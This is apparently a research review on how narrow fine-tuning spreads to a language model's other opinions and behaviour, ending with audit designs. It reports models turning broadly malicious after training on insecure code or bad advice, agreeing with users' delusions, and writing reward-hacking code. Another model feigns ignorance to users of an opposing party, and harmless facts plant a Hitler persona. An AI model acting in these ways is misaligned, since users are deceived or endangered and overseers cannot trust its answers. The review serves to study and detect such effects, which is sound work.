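The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B. The average shift was −0.04 after right-leaning economics, about a fifth of the shift in GPT-4.1, and +0.09 after left-leaning economics, about half. The models trained on balanced economics answers also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. A developer who wanted a neutral economics assistant could therefore shift its opinions on other topics without noticing.

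### Can examples in the prompt predict the spread?

Few-shot prompting takes much less compute than fine-tuning, so it would be useful if it could predict which opinions fine-tuning will shift. Graham and colleagues found that five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did on new questions about economics, but much less on other subjects. The right-leaning examples had little effect on most of those other subjects. Where the examples shifted the model, fine-tuning usually shifted it further in the same direction.

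The preview can also miss changes. Fine-tuning sometimes shifted a category that did not shift when the examples were shown in the prompt, especially where the model's safety training would normally suppress an answer. Graham and colleagues also tried the method on another group's examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning on these examples is known to make models behave harmfully in other areas, but showing them in the prompt did not. So although a shift in the preview is a useful warning, the absence of one is weak evidence that fine-tuning will be safe.

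Examples in a prompt may not predict the effects of fine-tuning equally well in every model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show each of 24 traits, such as sycophancy or risk-taking, and measured the effect on the other 23. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effects of eight prompt examples on the other traits correlated at only 0.16 with those of supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.67 in the version of the model without instruction training. Describing the trait in a system prompt predicted the effects better overall, with a correlation of 0.58. By contrast, Graham and colleagues had found that examples imitated fine-tuning better than descriptions of a persona did.

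### Accurate advice in a wellness tone

Graham and colleagues' food-safety experiment comes closer to testing source credibility than their other tests, because it measured how readily a model goes along with a false claim. The researchers presented each model with users who described dangerous delusions and scored how firmly it pushed back. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74. Training on accurate food-safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine lowered the score to 0.58, training on research-backed but selective advertisements for food supplements lowered it to 0.59, and training on pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10.

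One user believed that a 5G tower was causing intrusive thoughts. The original model firmly corrected this belief, but the wellness-trained model expressed sympathy and called the user's wish to take decisive action understandable. Its training examples gave advice on matters such as keeping a refrigerator cold enough, and none required it to agree with false beliefs.

The model may have pushed back less because it now gave the user's word more weight, or because it still judged the claim false but had become gentler in tone. The pushback score does not distinguish between these explanations, but asking the model directly whether 5G towers cause intrusive thoughts, with no distressed user in the conversation, would help.

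The wellness answers differed from the plain ones in content as well as tone. In one pair, the plain answer explains that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator. The wellness answer leaves this out and describes the speaker's own habits with a thermometer. Some of the effect may therefore come from replacing technical explanation with personal advice.

Graham and colleagues also scored the food-safety models on a scale from scientific to credulous. The wellness-trained model became more credulous by 0.48 on health, 0.41 on weather and 0.53 on architecture. It also moved 0.27 in the same direction on control questions that don't test credulity, such as one about jigsaw puzzles, which is more than its shift of 0.24 on science. Training on plain scientific answers moved the control scores by 0.27 the other way. The scale must therefore partly reflect style, which makes it weaker evidence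 of a change in judgement than the pushback score, which measures how the model responds to a false claim.

### Opposite loyalties, similar shifts

A model's political answers can also change in a direction that its training would not suggest. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the question "What's your favorite sports team?", one with 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states and the other with 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

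Each model then rated its support for nine causes and institutions from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95% of the probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread the probability more widely, sometimes centred on a different value, but their ratings resembled each other on most questions. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one.

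Terry offers two explanations unrelated to regional politics. The original model tended to deny having personal opinions, so the training may have taught it to express some. The fine-tuned models had also become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

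If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its greater support for gun rights might have looked like evidence for the hypothesis. Training in opposite directions makes it possible to separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of the training in general. If the two trainings shift a score by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the shared and directional parts are

$$\frac{\Delta_A + \Delta_B}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}.$$

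Graham and colleagues' left- and right-leaning economics models shifted in political lean by an average of +0.168 and −0.186, respectively. The shared part of these shifts (their mean) is −0.009, and the directional part (half the difference between them) is 0.177, so almost all of the shift depended on which opinions the model had learned.

Their results on extreme views look quite different. They asked 85 questions that invited hard-left views and scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.11, the left-leaning economics model 0.37 and the right-leaning one 0.31. The shared part of the increase was 0.23 and the directional part only 0.03. On questions that invited hard-right views, the shared part was again larger, at about 0.14 compared with 0.06 for the directional part. Much of the increase in extremity therefore came from something both trainings had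 in common, perhaps practice in stating firm views.

Hunter and colleagues trained three models on neutral examples, designed to encourage no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved the 24 traits about half as far as training on one trait typically moved the others. Predicting that each SFT run would have the average side effects of the other runs, regardless of the trait it targeted, gave a correlation of 0.58 with the actual results. A good part of the apparent spread may therefore come from fine-tuning a given model on almost anything.

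Other side effects can be hard to predict. Hunter and colleagues found that SFT to encourage cooperation made all three of their models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Across all their methods, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the change in the trained trait. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so individual results such as the one for cooperation are less certain than the overall pattern.

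### Reactions that carry a belief

Spread can still be specific when compared with the effect of neutral training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction was written from the point of view of someone who felt worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. There were about 343 examples for each belief, and hardly any named it.

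The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief, and the model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest probability per token. The analysis covered five kinds of question that were absent from the training, such as how the speaker would cope with a problem or explain an event. Averaged over the six beliefs, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time, depending on the model, up from 16.7%.

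Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not reproduce this pattern, but it increased choices of the "worthy" reply by 14 to 24 percentage points in the three models tested. Training on "worthy" reactions increased them by a further 5 to 17 points. A comparison with the original model alone would therefore have greatly overstated the belief's effect.

The questionnaire is closely related to the training, because both concern the speaker's view of itself. Part of the shift was also a general preference for a certain kind of reply. Subtracting the score that each reply received after a neutral prompt left only 6.1 points of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, and this remainder was not specific to the trained belief.

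The effect spread further in tests of behaviour. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to feel incapable answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to feel capable, although the training data contained no such questions. The researchers had predicted this effect, and it appeared in all five sets of models they tested. But a measure of trust changed according to whether the trained belief was positive or negative, regardless of which belief it was, and conformity did not change. Conformity is probably the closest of these measures to source weighting, so this result gives no reason to expect that changing a model's self-image will change how much it defers to sources.

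### Opinions and facts

Some training changes what a model knows or says about its subject, with little effect on anything else. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, reports that fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations most affected a model's answers to direct political questions. The effect weakened as questions became more distant in meaning, but it still influenced results on a separate test for gender bias.

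The other models were trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Their expressed attitudes changed when they were asked directly about these subjects, but not when they were asked loosely related questions or given practical tasks. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to behaviour more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. However, the comparison changes the subject as well as the format. Liberal and conservative outlooks already cover many issues, whereas factory farming is a single issue, so the effects of the conversations might have spread further in any format.

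Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of format by presenting the same reactions in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift on untrained questions was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Training therefore spread further when the model spoke in its own voice, but the other formats produced at least half as large a shift.

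In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) found much narrower effects. They examined passages about animal welfare that a group of volunteers had added to Wikipedia articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated ones, then estimated how much each passage helped the model predict text on various questions.

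In each of five training runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same organisations, such as how many stores a supermarket has, only four to six of the top ten came from the volunteers, about as many as expected by chance. The volunteers' average advantage over the unrelated passages was 6 to 30 times smaller on these other questions.

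A separate copy of the model, trained only on the volunteers' passages, became better at predicting new text about animal welfare. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between, fell from 11.9 to 8.4. On unrelated text, its perplexity rose slightly, from 15.5 to 16.1. Perplexity measures only prediction, so these results don't show whether the model's opinions changed on animal welfare or any other subject, although the paper's title refers to "LLM values".

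### Writing style and tribal loyalty

Fine-tuning a model on text in a politician's style can shift its political answers even when the content is not political. One experimenter took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model that rated the results for political bias labelled nearly all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers to the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. A smaller effect remained when half the excerpts kept their original wording.

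This resembles the wellness result, since in both cases the style of the text seems to have mattered more than its subject. But this result comes from a single experiment with one questionnaire. Rewriting the essay in another loud, emphatic style would show whether the effect depends on Trump in particular.

A harder test is whether a model can learn to treat users differently depending on whether they share its preferences. In a small experiment, researchers gave both Qwen3-14B and the user a favourite fruit, then trained the model to agree with users who shared its favourite and disagree with those who did not. The training questions were about politics and language research. When the researchers switched to philosophy questions and film preferences, they found no significant difference from the original model. Because they changed both the questions and the preferences, they could not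 tell which change had prevented the rule from carrying over.

In a second version, the model learned to help users who shared its taste in fruit and to hedge or refuse with users who didn't. This behaviour carried over weakly to politics. When told that it supported the Democrats and that the user was a Republican, the model claimed not to know the smallest prime number ending in 5. Hinting at the user's party did not have this effect. The experimenters judged the second version by reading examples and did not measure how often the behaviour occurred.

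### What separates wide spread from narrow?

The studies use different scales, so the sizes in the table below are not directly comparable.

| Training data | Model | What the tests covered | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics answers (Graham and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Other political subjects and everyday choices | As trained: −0.186 and +0.168 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Economics answers (Graham and colleagues) | Gemma-3 12B | Other political subjects and everyday choices | As trained: −0.04 and +0.09 |
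| Food-safety advice in a wellness tone (Graham and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Replies to users with delusions | Less pushback: 0.74 to 0.58 |
| Reactions based on one belief (Wu and colleagues) | Ten models | Other questions about the self | As trained: 14 to 24 points |
| One of 24 traits (Hunter and colleagues) | Three models | The other 23 traits | Varied: about a quarter of the change in the trained trait |
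| Favourite sports teams (Terry) | Qwen2.5-32B | Nine political questions | Similar for opposite loyalties, with no clear lean |
| Political conversations (*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*) | – | Worldview and gender bias | Weaker with distance, but still present |
| Documents on three social issues (*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*) | – | Loosely related questions and practical tasks | None found |
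| Wikipedia passages on animal welfare (Brazilek and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | Other questions about the same organisations | Influence 6 to 30 times smaller than on animal welfare |
| Neutral text in Trump's style | GPT-4.1 | Political questionnaire | More authoritarian |
| Agreement based on taste in fruit | Qwen3-14B | Philosophy questions with tastes in films | No significant change |

Spread tends to be wider when the model learns to speak from a consistent point of view. Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Besides comparing formats, they replaced some of the reactions in the training set. Replacing them with reactions from a different belief weakened the specific effect of the trained belief more than replacing them with neutral reactions did.

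It may also matter whether the model already links the trained preference to a wider outlook. Economic opinions have obvious political associations, and six models that labelled the music answers without seeing the researchers' labels largely agreed on which were left- and right-coded. A taste for Southern sports teams may be a weaker clue. Terry's data also contained only team names, while the economics answers gave reasons, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

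Training a model on documents that link a preference to a broader value does not reliably make the preference spread. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes models that were first trained on documents linking cream cheese with either affordability or America, and then trained to favour cream cheese. If the link worked, the cheese training should have strengthened the associated value. In the Llama and OLMo models, adding the affordability documents did not improve on the cheese training alone. In Qwen, the documents had their effect with or without the cheese training.

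These results suggest that how far a preference for a source spreads could depend as much on how the model learns it as on the preference itself. Song and colleagues' training answers selected a product without giving a reason, so they were more like Terry's lists of teams than the economics answers. Fine-tuning a model to explain, in its own voice, why one newspaper deserves more trust than another would be closer to the training whose effects spread widely. Real newspapers also have political reputations, so a preference for one could plausibly affect political answers more than a preference for an invented shop such as Kelto would.

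## Why would a narrow preference spread?

Most explanations of spread come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

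In one control, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model still learned to write flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the spread, which also depended on users not having asked for them.

Other kinds of data have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and the incorrect advice produced broad misalignment in every case. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice did not produce broad misalignment.

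Researchers have mostly tested these explanations on harmful behaviour. A preference for one newspaper over another is much milder, so applying the explanations to source preferences is an inference. The explanations are compatible, so more than one may be right.

### The persona explanation

A language model learns to predict text written by many kinds of people, which is easier if it can infer from a passage what kind of person wrote it. According to the persona explanation, the model uses this ability during fine-tuning to infer what kind of speaker would give the training answers, and then responds to other prompts as that speaker would.

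Bayes' rule gives an idealised version. For two possible speakers *a* and *b* and training data *D*, made up of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the odds after training are

$$\frac{P(a\mid D)}{P(b\mid D)}=\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,a)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,b)}.$$

Suppose a malicious adviser starts out 1,000 times less likely than a helpful one, and each training answer is three times as likely to come from the malicious adviser. Ten examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the malicious adviser about 59 times as likely as the helpful one. The formula shows how a few examples with a consistent slant could be enough, although real training doesn't carry out this calculation. The formula also fits the control with the security class, where a helpful teacher is about as likely as a malicious programmer to supply insecure code, so each ratio is close to one and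 the odds barely change.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and it took on Hitler's persona. Adopting the persona of a nineteenth-century speaker would explain both the bird names and the telegraph answer, even though the two subjects have little in common.

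Wang and colleagues looked for such a speaker inside GPT-4o using model diffing, which compares a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. Their method had four steps.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activations of one layer into a few active components, called features, out of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.
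2. They measured how active each feature was before and after training on incorrect advice, and kept the 1,000 that had increased the most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model and subtracted it from those of misaligned models, a technique called steering. This left ten features that strongly increased misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted.
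4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering provides causal evidence, not just a correlation, that these features can produce misaligned answers. But the feature names are the researchers' interpretation, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

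Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, although it gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a set of example answers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training draws on a representation the model already has. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

The explanation may also account for how ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences its answers even when a system prompt specifies a different character. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should then affect answers under any system prompt. They taught two small models four behaviours, including mentioning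 goblins, under 15 different system prompts. The further a prompt's internal representation was from the default before training, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" system prompt as it would with no prompt, before teaching it the behaviours under that playful prompt. For reward hacking (writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones), the gap between the rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 18.5 percentage points to roughly zero. For goblins, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. The study measured spread between system prompts, not between subjects, but it suggests that training a source preference with no system prompt changes the persona from which behaviours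 spread most widely.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models given a system prompt to be evil. The fine-tuned models gave less evil answers the further a question was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and evilness. The average for the prompted models was −0.08, so Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something other than give a model a general evil persona.

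The models behind that average varied widely, however. The four prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in OLMo the prompted and fine-tuned versions behaved almost identically (−0.66 and −0.65). A persona might also be stronger in contexts that resemble its training. The result is evidence against a complete switch of character but is compatible with a partial one.

A more basic problem with the persona explanation is that one can invent a suitable speaker after almost any result. Terry's models did not move left after training on coastal sports teams or right after training on Southern ones, but if they had, the explanation would have seemed obvious. It is informative only when someone names the speaker in advance and says what else that speaker would believe.

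### Overlapping features and easy solutions

A narrow preference might spread because the model's features overlap, which would not require a speaker. A layer with 4,096 activations has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but models seem to represent far more features than that, so many of the features' directions must overlap. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) use this overlap to explain emergent misalignment, arguing that training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features with similar directions.

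If *u* and *v* are the directions of two features, each of length 1, and training adds λ*u* to the activations, the amount of the second feature changes by

$$\lambda\,(u\cdot v).$$

With λ = 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the second feature grows by 3 even though no training example involved it. If the directions were at right angles, the second feature would not change.

On this account, spread should depend on how close a question is to the training data in the model's activations, and researchers should be able to measure this closeness before any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 questions from real chats, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way. They computed the average activation of the training prompts in the original model and measured each question's distance from it. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evilness. Across 12 combinations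 of model and dataset, distance and evilness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the more the activations for test prompts overlapped with those for training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning changed both sets of activations. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 22% to 52% of the variation in how well-behaved the answers were afterwards.

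Superficial features of the data matter more than the persona explanation would suggest. Li and colleagues rewrote advice and chat data as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment. One of the datasets consisted of odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and Woodruff had shown in 2025 that it causes emergent misalignment. In its original form, it changed Qwen2.5-32B's activations in a similar direction to bad medical advice (a cosine similarity of 0.80). When the same tastes appeared as the output of a Python function, the similarity fell to −0.12.

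Even the length of the training answers can affect whether a model becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples and then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

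The effect of format favours overlap over persona as an explanation, because a persona that loves recorder solos would presumably be the same in prose and in Python. Yet the similarity of 0.80 between bad medical advice and bad taste in music is hard to explain by subject matter. Something more general connects them, perhaps a feature for strange or unwelcome answers or a type of speaker. In either case, closeness in activation space would correlate with spread. To show that overlap causes the spread, researchers would have to change the angle between two features and show that the spread changes with it.

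Overlap also doesn't explain why training doesn't find a solution that affects only the training subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally if the training also penalised changes to its other answers. But the broad solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances, so ordinary training tends to find it first. Roughly, "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". Similarly, "trust this tabloid" may be easier to learn than "trust this tabloid on health".

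Many broad rules can fit the same examples, so simplicity does not determine which one a model will learn. Li and colleagues also found that different datasets lead to different broad solutions. When they removed the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

### A shared representation of credibility

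Source preferences could also spread if a model uses one internal representation of credibility for journals, newspapers and experts. Training that changes its response to one kind of source could then change its response to the others. No study has tested this by fine-tuning a preference, but there is evidence that models have such a representation.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source always used the same number but presented it in different ways, from a bare claim to a full description of the method with statistics. If the model's own estimate is $\hat y$, the source's is *a* and the average of the others is *c*, the source's influence is

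$$\frac{\hat y - c}{a - c}.$$

Influence is 0 when the model follows the other sources and 1 when it follows the source in question. In one case, the other sources put customer retention at around 82% and an analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52–55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91, even though it had identified the analyst's confidence interval, 48.97% to 49.03%, as suspiciously narrow.

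A plausible description of the method greatly increased a lone source's influence. Valid statistics increased it further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect. Technical jargon from the wrong field did almost nothing, so difficult words alone were not enough. The models responded to text that sounded like competent analysis, even when its statistics were impossible.

The 74% is an average over three scenarios, and the models recognised the flaw better in some than in others. When they reviewed the claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval for customer retention 95% to 100% of the time, but the impossible result about advertising at most 23% of the time. In the retention scenario, several models did discount the bad statistics. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in that scenario, with 25% being an equal share.

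| Model | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

The first three models gave the analyst practically no extra credit for impossible statistics. They didn't penalize the analyst for them either, though a careful reader probably would.

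Pradhan and Goley also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish sound from unsuitable methodology using the activations of two of the models. They trained it on one scenario and tested it on the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1. A probe for whether the numbers were valid scored only 0.52 and 0.56. The models thus represent the appearance of good methodology similarly in finance, marketing and public health, which a shared representation of credibility would require.

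*Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, provides some evidence about the effect of a source's name, as distinct from a text's tone. It tested how far an outlet's reputation outweighed the evidence in an article. Adjusting one direction in the activations reduced this effect by 41%, while an instruction to ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%. That direction matters, but it probably isn't the whole mechanism. Shapira and colleagues' experiment also suggests a shared mechanism, because disabling the weights behind deference to users made models less responsive to experts too.

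Fine-tuning seems able to strengthen such representations. In *Do You Trust Me?* (2026), probes could detect trustworthiness from a single attention head, one small component of a model, with 62–67% accuracy. Fine-tuning with LoRA made the signal clearer at some layers without moving it. Pradhan and Goley similarly report that reinforcement learning sharpened the distinction between good and bad methodology but did not teach the models to check numbers.

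### Conflict with what the model believes

Training a model to state things it takes to be false may cause a different kind of spread. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this with wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They had a model write the answers and repeatedly make them worse, then sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and one of the most wrong was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

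When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the mathematics answers, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment increased with the original model's disbelief in the training answers, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers in free-form responses but still assigned more probability to the right answers in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

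An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the sea is less credible than one that puts it in Madrid, but it also sounds more like a joke or a lie. The persona explanation would therefore also predict more spread from it. Consistent with this, training on answers that were further from the truth increased internal signs of dishonesty, overconfidence and scheming.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model the same false outcomes for 12 recent events in two ways. For one dataset, they told the model that wrote the training answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described to it a coherent world in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training. The coherent version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the models trained on it generally believed the false outcome more. Among the models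 trained on the first version, those in which a probe found more remaining belief in the truth were also more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other.

The two datasets had similar internal signs of dishonesty and other traits, which suggests that conflict has an effect beyond persona's. But the researchers measured only eight traits, and the datasets differed in wording as well as believability. Misalignment also rose more slowly in the models trained on the coherent version even when the same amount of belief in the truth remained, so belief wasn't the only influence.

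Wang and colleagues' results fit the conflict explanation less well. In their experiments, subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice, although obvious errors should be less plausible to a model. Their scoring may explain part of this, because training on obvious errors produced more absurd answers, which they counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. The conflict explanation also has no direct support yet for DPO, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only SFT with LoRA.

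### A tabloid against a medical journal

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on pairs of contradictory health reports, one labelled with the name of a tabloid and the other with the name of a medical journal. The training answer always agrees with the tabloid report, whereas before fine-tuning the model almost always agreed with the journal report. The table shows what each explanation predicts at the four distances. These predictions are inferred from the explanations, and nobody has run the experiment.

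| Distance | Persona | Overlapping features | Shared credibility | Conflict with belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New health reports from the two outlets | Tabloid gains | Tabloid gains | Tabloid gains | Tabloid gains |
| 2. Other sources, such as a celebrity magazine against a physics journal | Magazine gains, as a tabloid enthusiast would prefer | Gain depends on how closely the model represents the new outlets to the old ones | The less credible source gains, whatever its type | No consistent change |
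| 3. Other tasks with sources, such as choosing a paper to cite | More trust in popular outlets and less in experts | Change if the prompts resemble the training prompts | Credentials and sound methods count for less | Some false or careless citations, from any kind of source |
| 4. Judgements without sources, such as views on tax or diet | Opinions and tone that the model associates with the tabloid's readers | Change on diet, little on tax | No change | Dishonest or harmful answers |

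The entries for conflict at the third and fourth distances assume that the model believes the tabloid's reports are false. If the reports were true, or described invented events that the model had no beliefs about, there should be little or no wider effect. Results at the first distance cannot distinguish between the explanations, because that row would change even if the model had learned the tabloid's name only as a shortcut. In that case, no other row would change.

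A good experiment would vary whether the tabloid's reports are true. One training set could contain true tabloid reports and false journal reports, another the reverse, and a third invented facts. If the conflict explanation is right, harmful answers at the fourth distance should appear mainly after training on false tabloid reports. In all three sets, the training answers should pick a report without saying the tabloid is more reliable, because that statement might also conflict with what the model has already learned.

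Conflict should play little part with the invented facts, so tests using them could focus on the other three explanations. To separate credibility from persona, researchers could ask about a subject with few cultural associations, such as the melting point of an alloy, and have an engineering handbook and an anonymous forum user give different answers. If the model has come to give less weight to credibility in general, it should side with the forum user more often than before. There is less reason to expect this if the model has adopted a persona based on tabloid readers, but its opinions should then change even on questions that name no source. To separate persona from overlap, researchers could put the same political question in ordinary conversation and in a programming exercise. A consistent persona should produce similar opinions in both, whereas if overlap is responsible, the change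 should depend on how far each version is from the training data.

The comparison would also have to allow for how strongly each model learned its preference. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. For each pair of subjects, the rates in different models and with different training settings fell close to a single line,

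$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where *p* is the rate of the behaviour and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose the tabloid preference follows such a line with α = −0.5 and β = 0.7. A model that sides with the tabloid in 84% of the trained comparisons would side with the less credible source in 58% of new ones, while a model that reached only 50% in training would do so in 31%. If the first model had learned from false reports and the second from true ones, the 27-point gap could look like an effect of falsehood even though it came entirely from stronger learning. Of the behaviours Mukherjee and colleagues studied, sycophancy is the closest to deferring to a source. Its rates in new subjects were about as high as in the trained one, while unsafe advice spread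 less completely.

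## How can a shifted source preference and its spread be detected?

The simplest way to detect a shifted source preference is to give a model the same choices before and after fine-tuning. Spread is harder to detect because an auditor has to decide which of many other subjects to test. So researchers have also looked for traces of fine-tuning inside models and tried to predict its side effects from the training data alone.

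### A before-and-after audit

Suppose again that a developer has fine-tuned a model on hotel listings so that it favours booking site A over site B. An auditor could test each of the four distances, using source swaps for the first three and ordinary questions for the last. Graham and colleagues tested political spread in a similar way, using unseen questions on the training subject and on ten other categories. The audit should include the trained subject even if the auditor only cares about spread, because finding no spread means little if the model never learned the preference.

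The audit also needs a control model, fine-tuned on the same listings but with A's name on the better hotel only half the time, like Song and colleagues' balanced training. Suppose the original model sides with a tabloid against a broadsheet in 30% of news comparisons, the control in 36%, and the model fine-tuned to prefer site A in 38%. Fine-tuning on hotel listings in general then accounts for 6 points of the 8-point rise, and the preference for site A for only 2. Without the control, all 8 points would seem to come from the preference.

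Each test has to show the options in every order, but this does not remove every effect of position bias. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4). If fine-tuning only weakened a model's habit of picking the first option, the model's source preference could appear to grow, so an auditor should also measure position bias before and after fine-tuning.

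### How many comparisons?

Small shifts take many comparisons to detect. Suppose the control chooses site A 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model 55%. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and an 80% chance, called its power, of finding one that does. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each model then needs about

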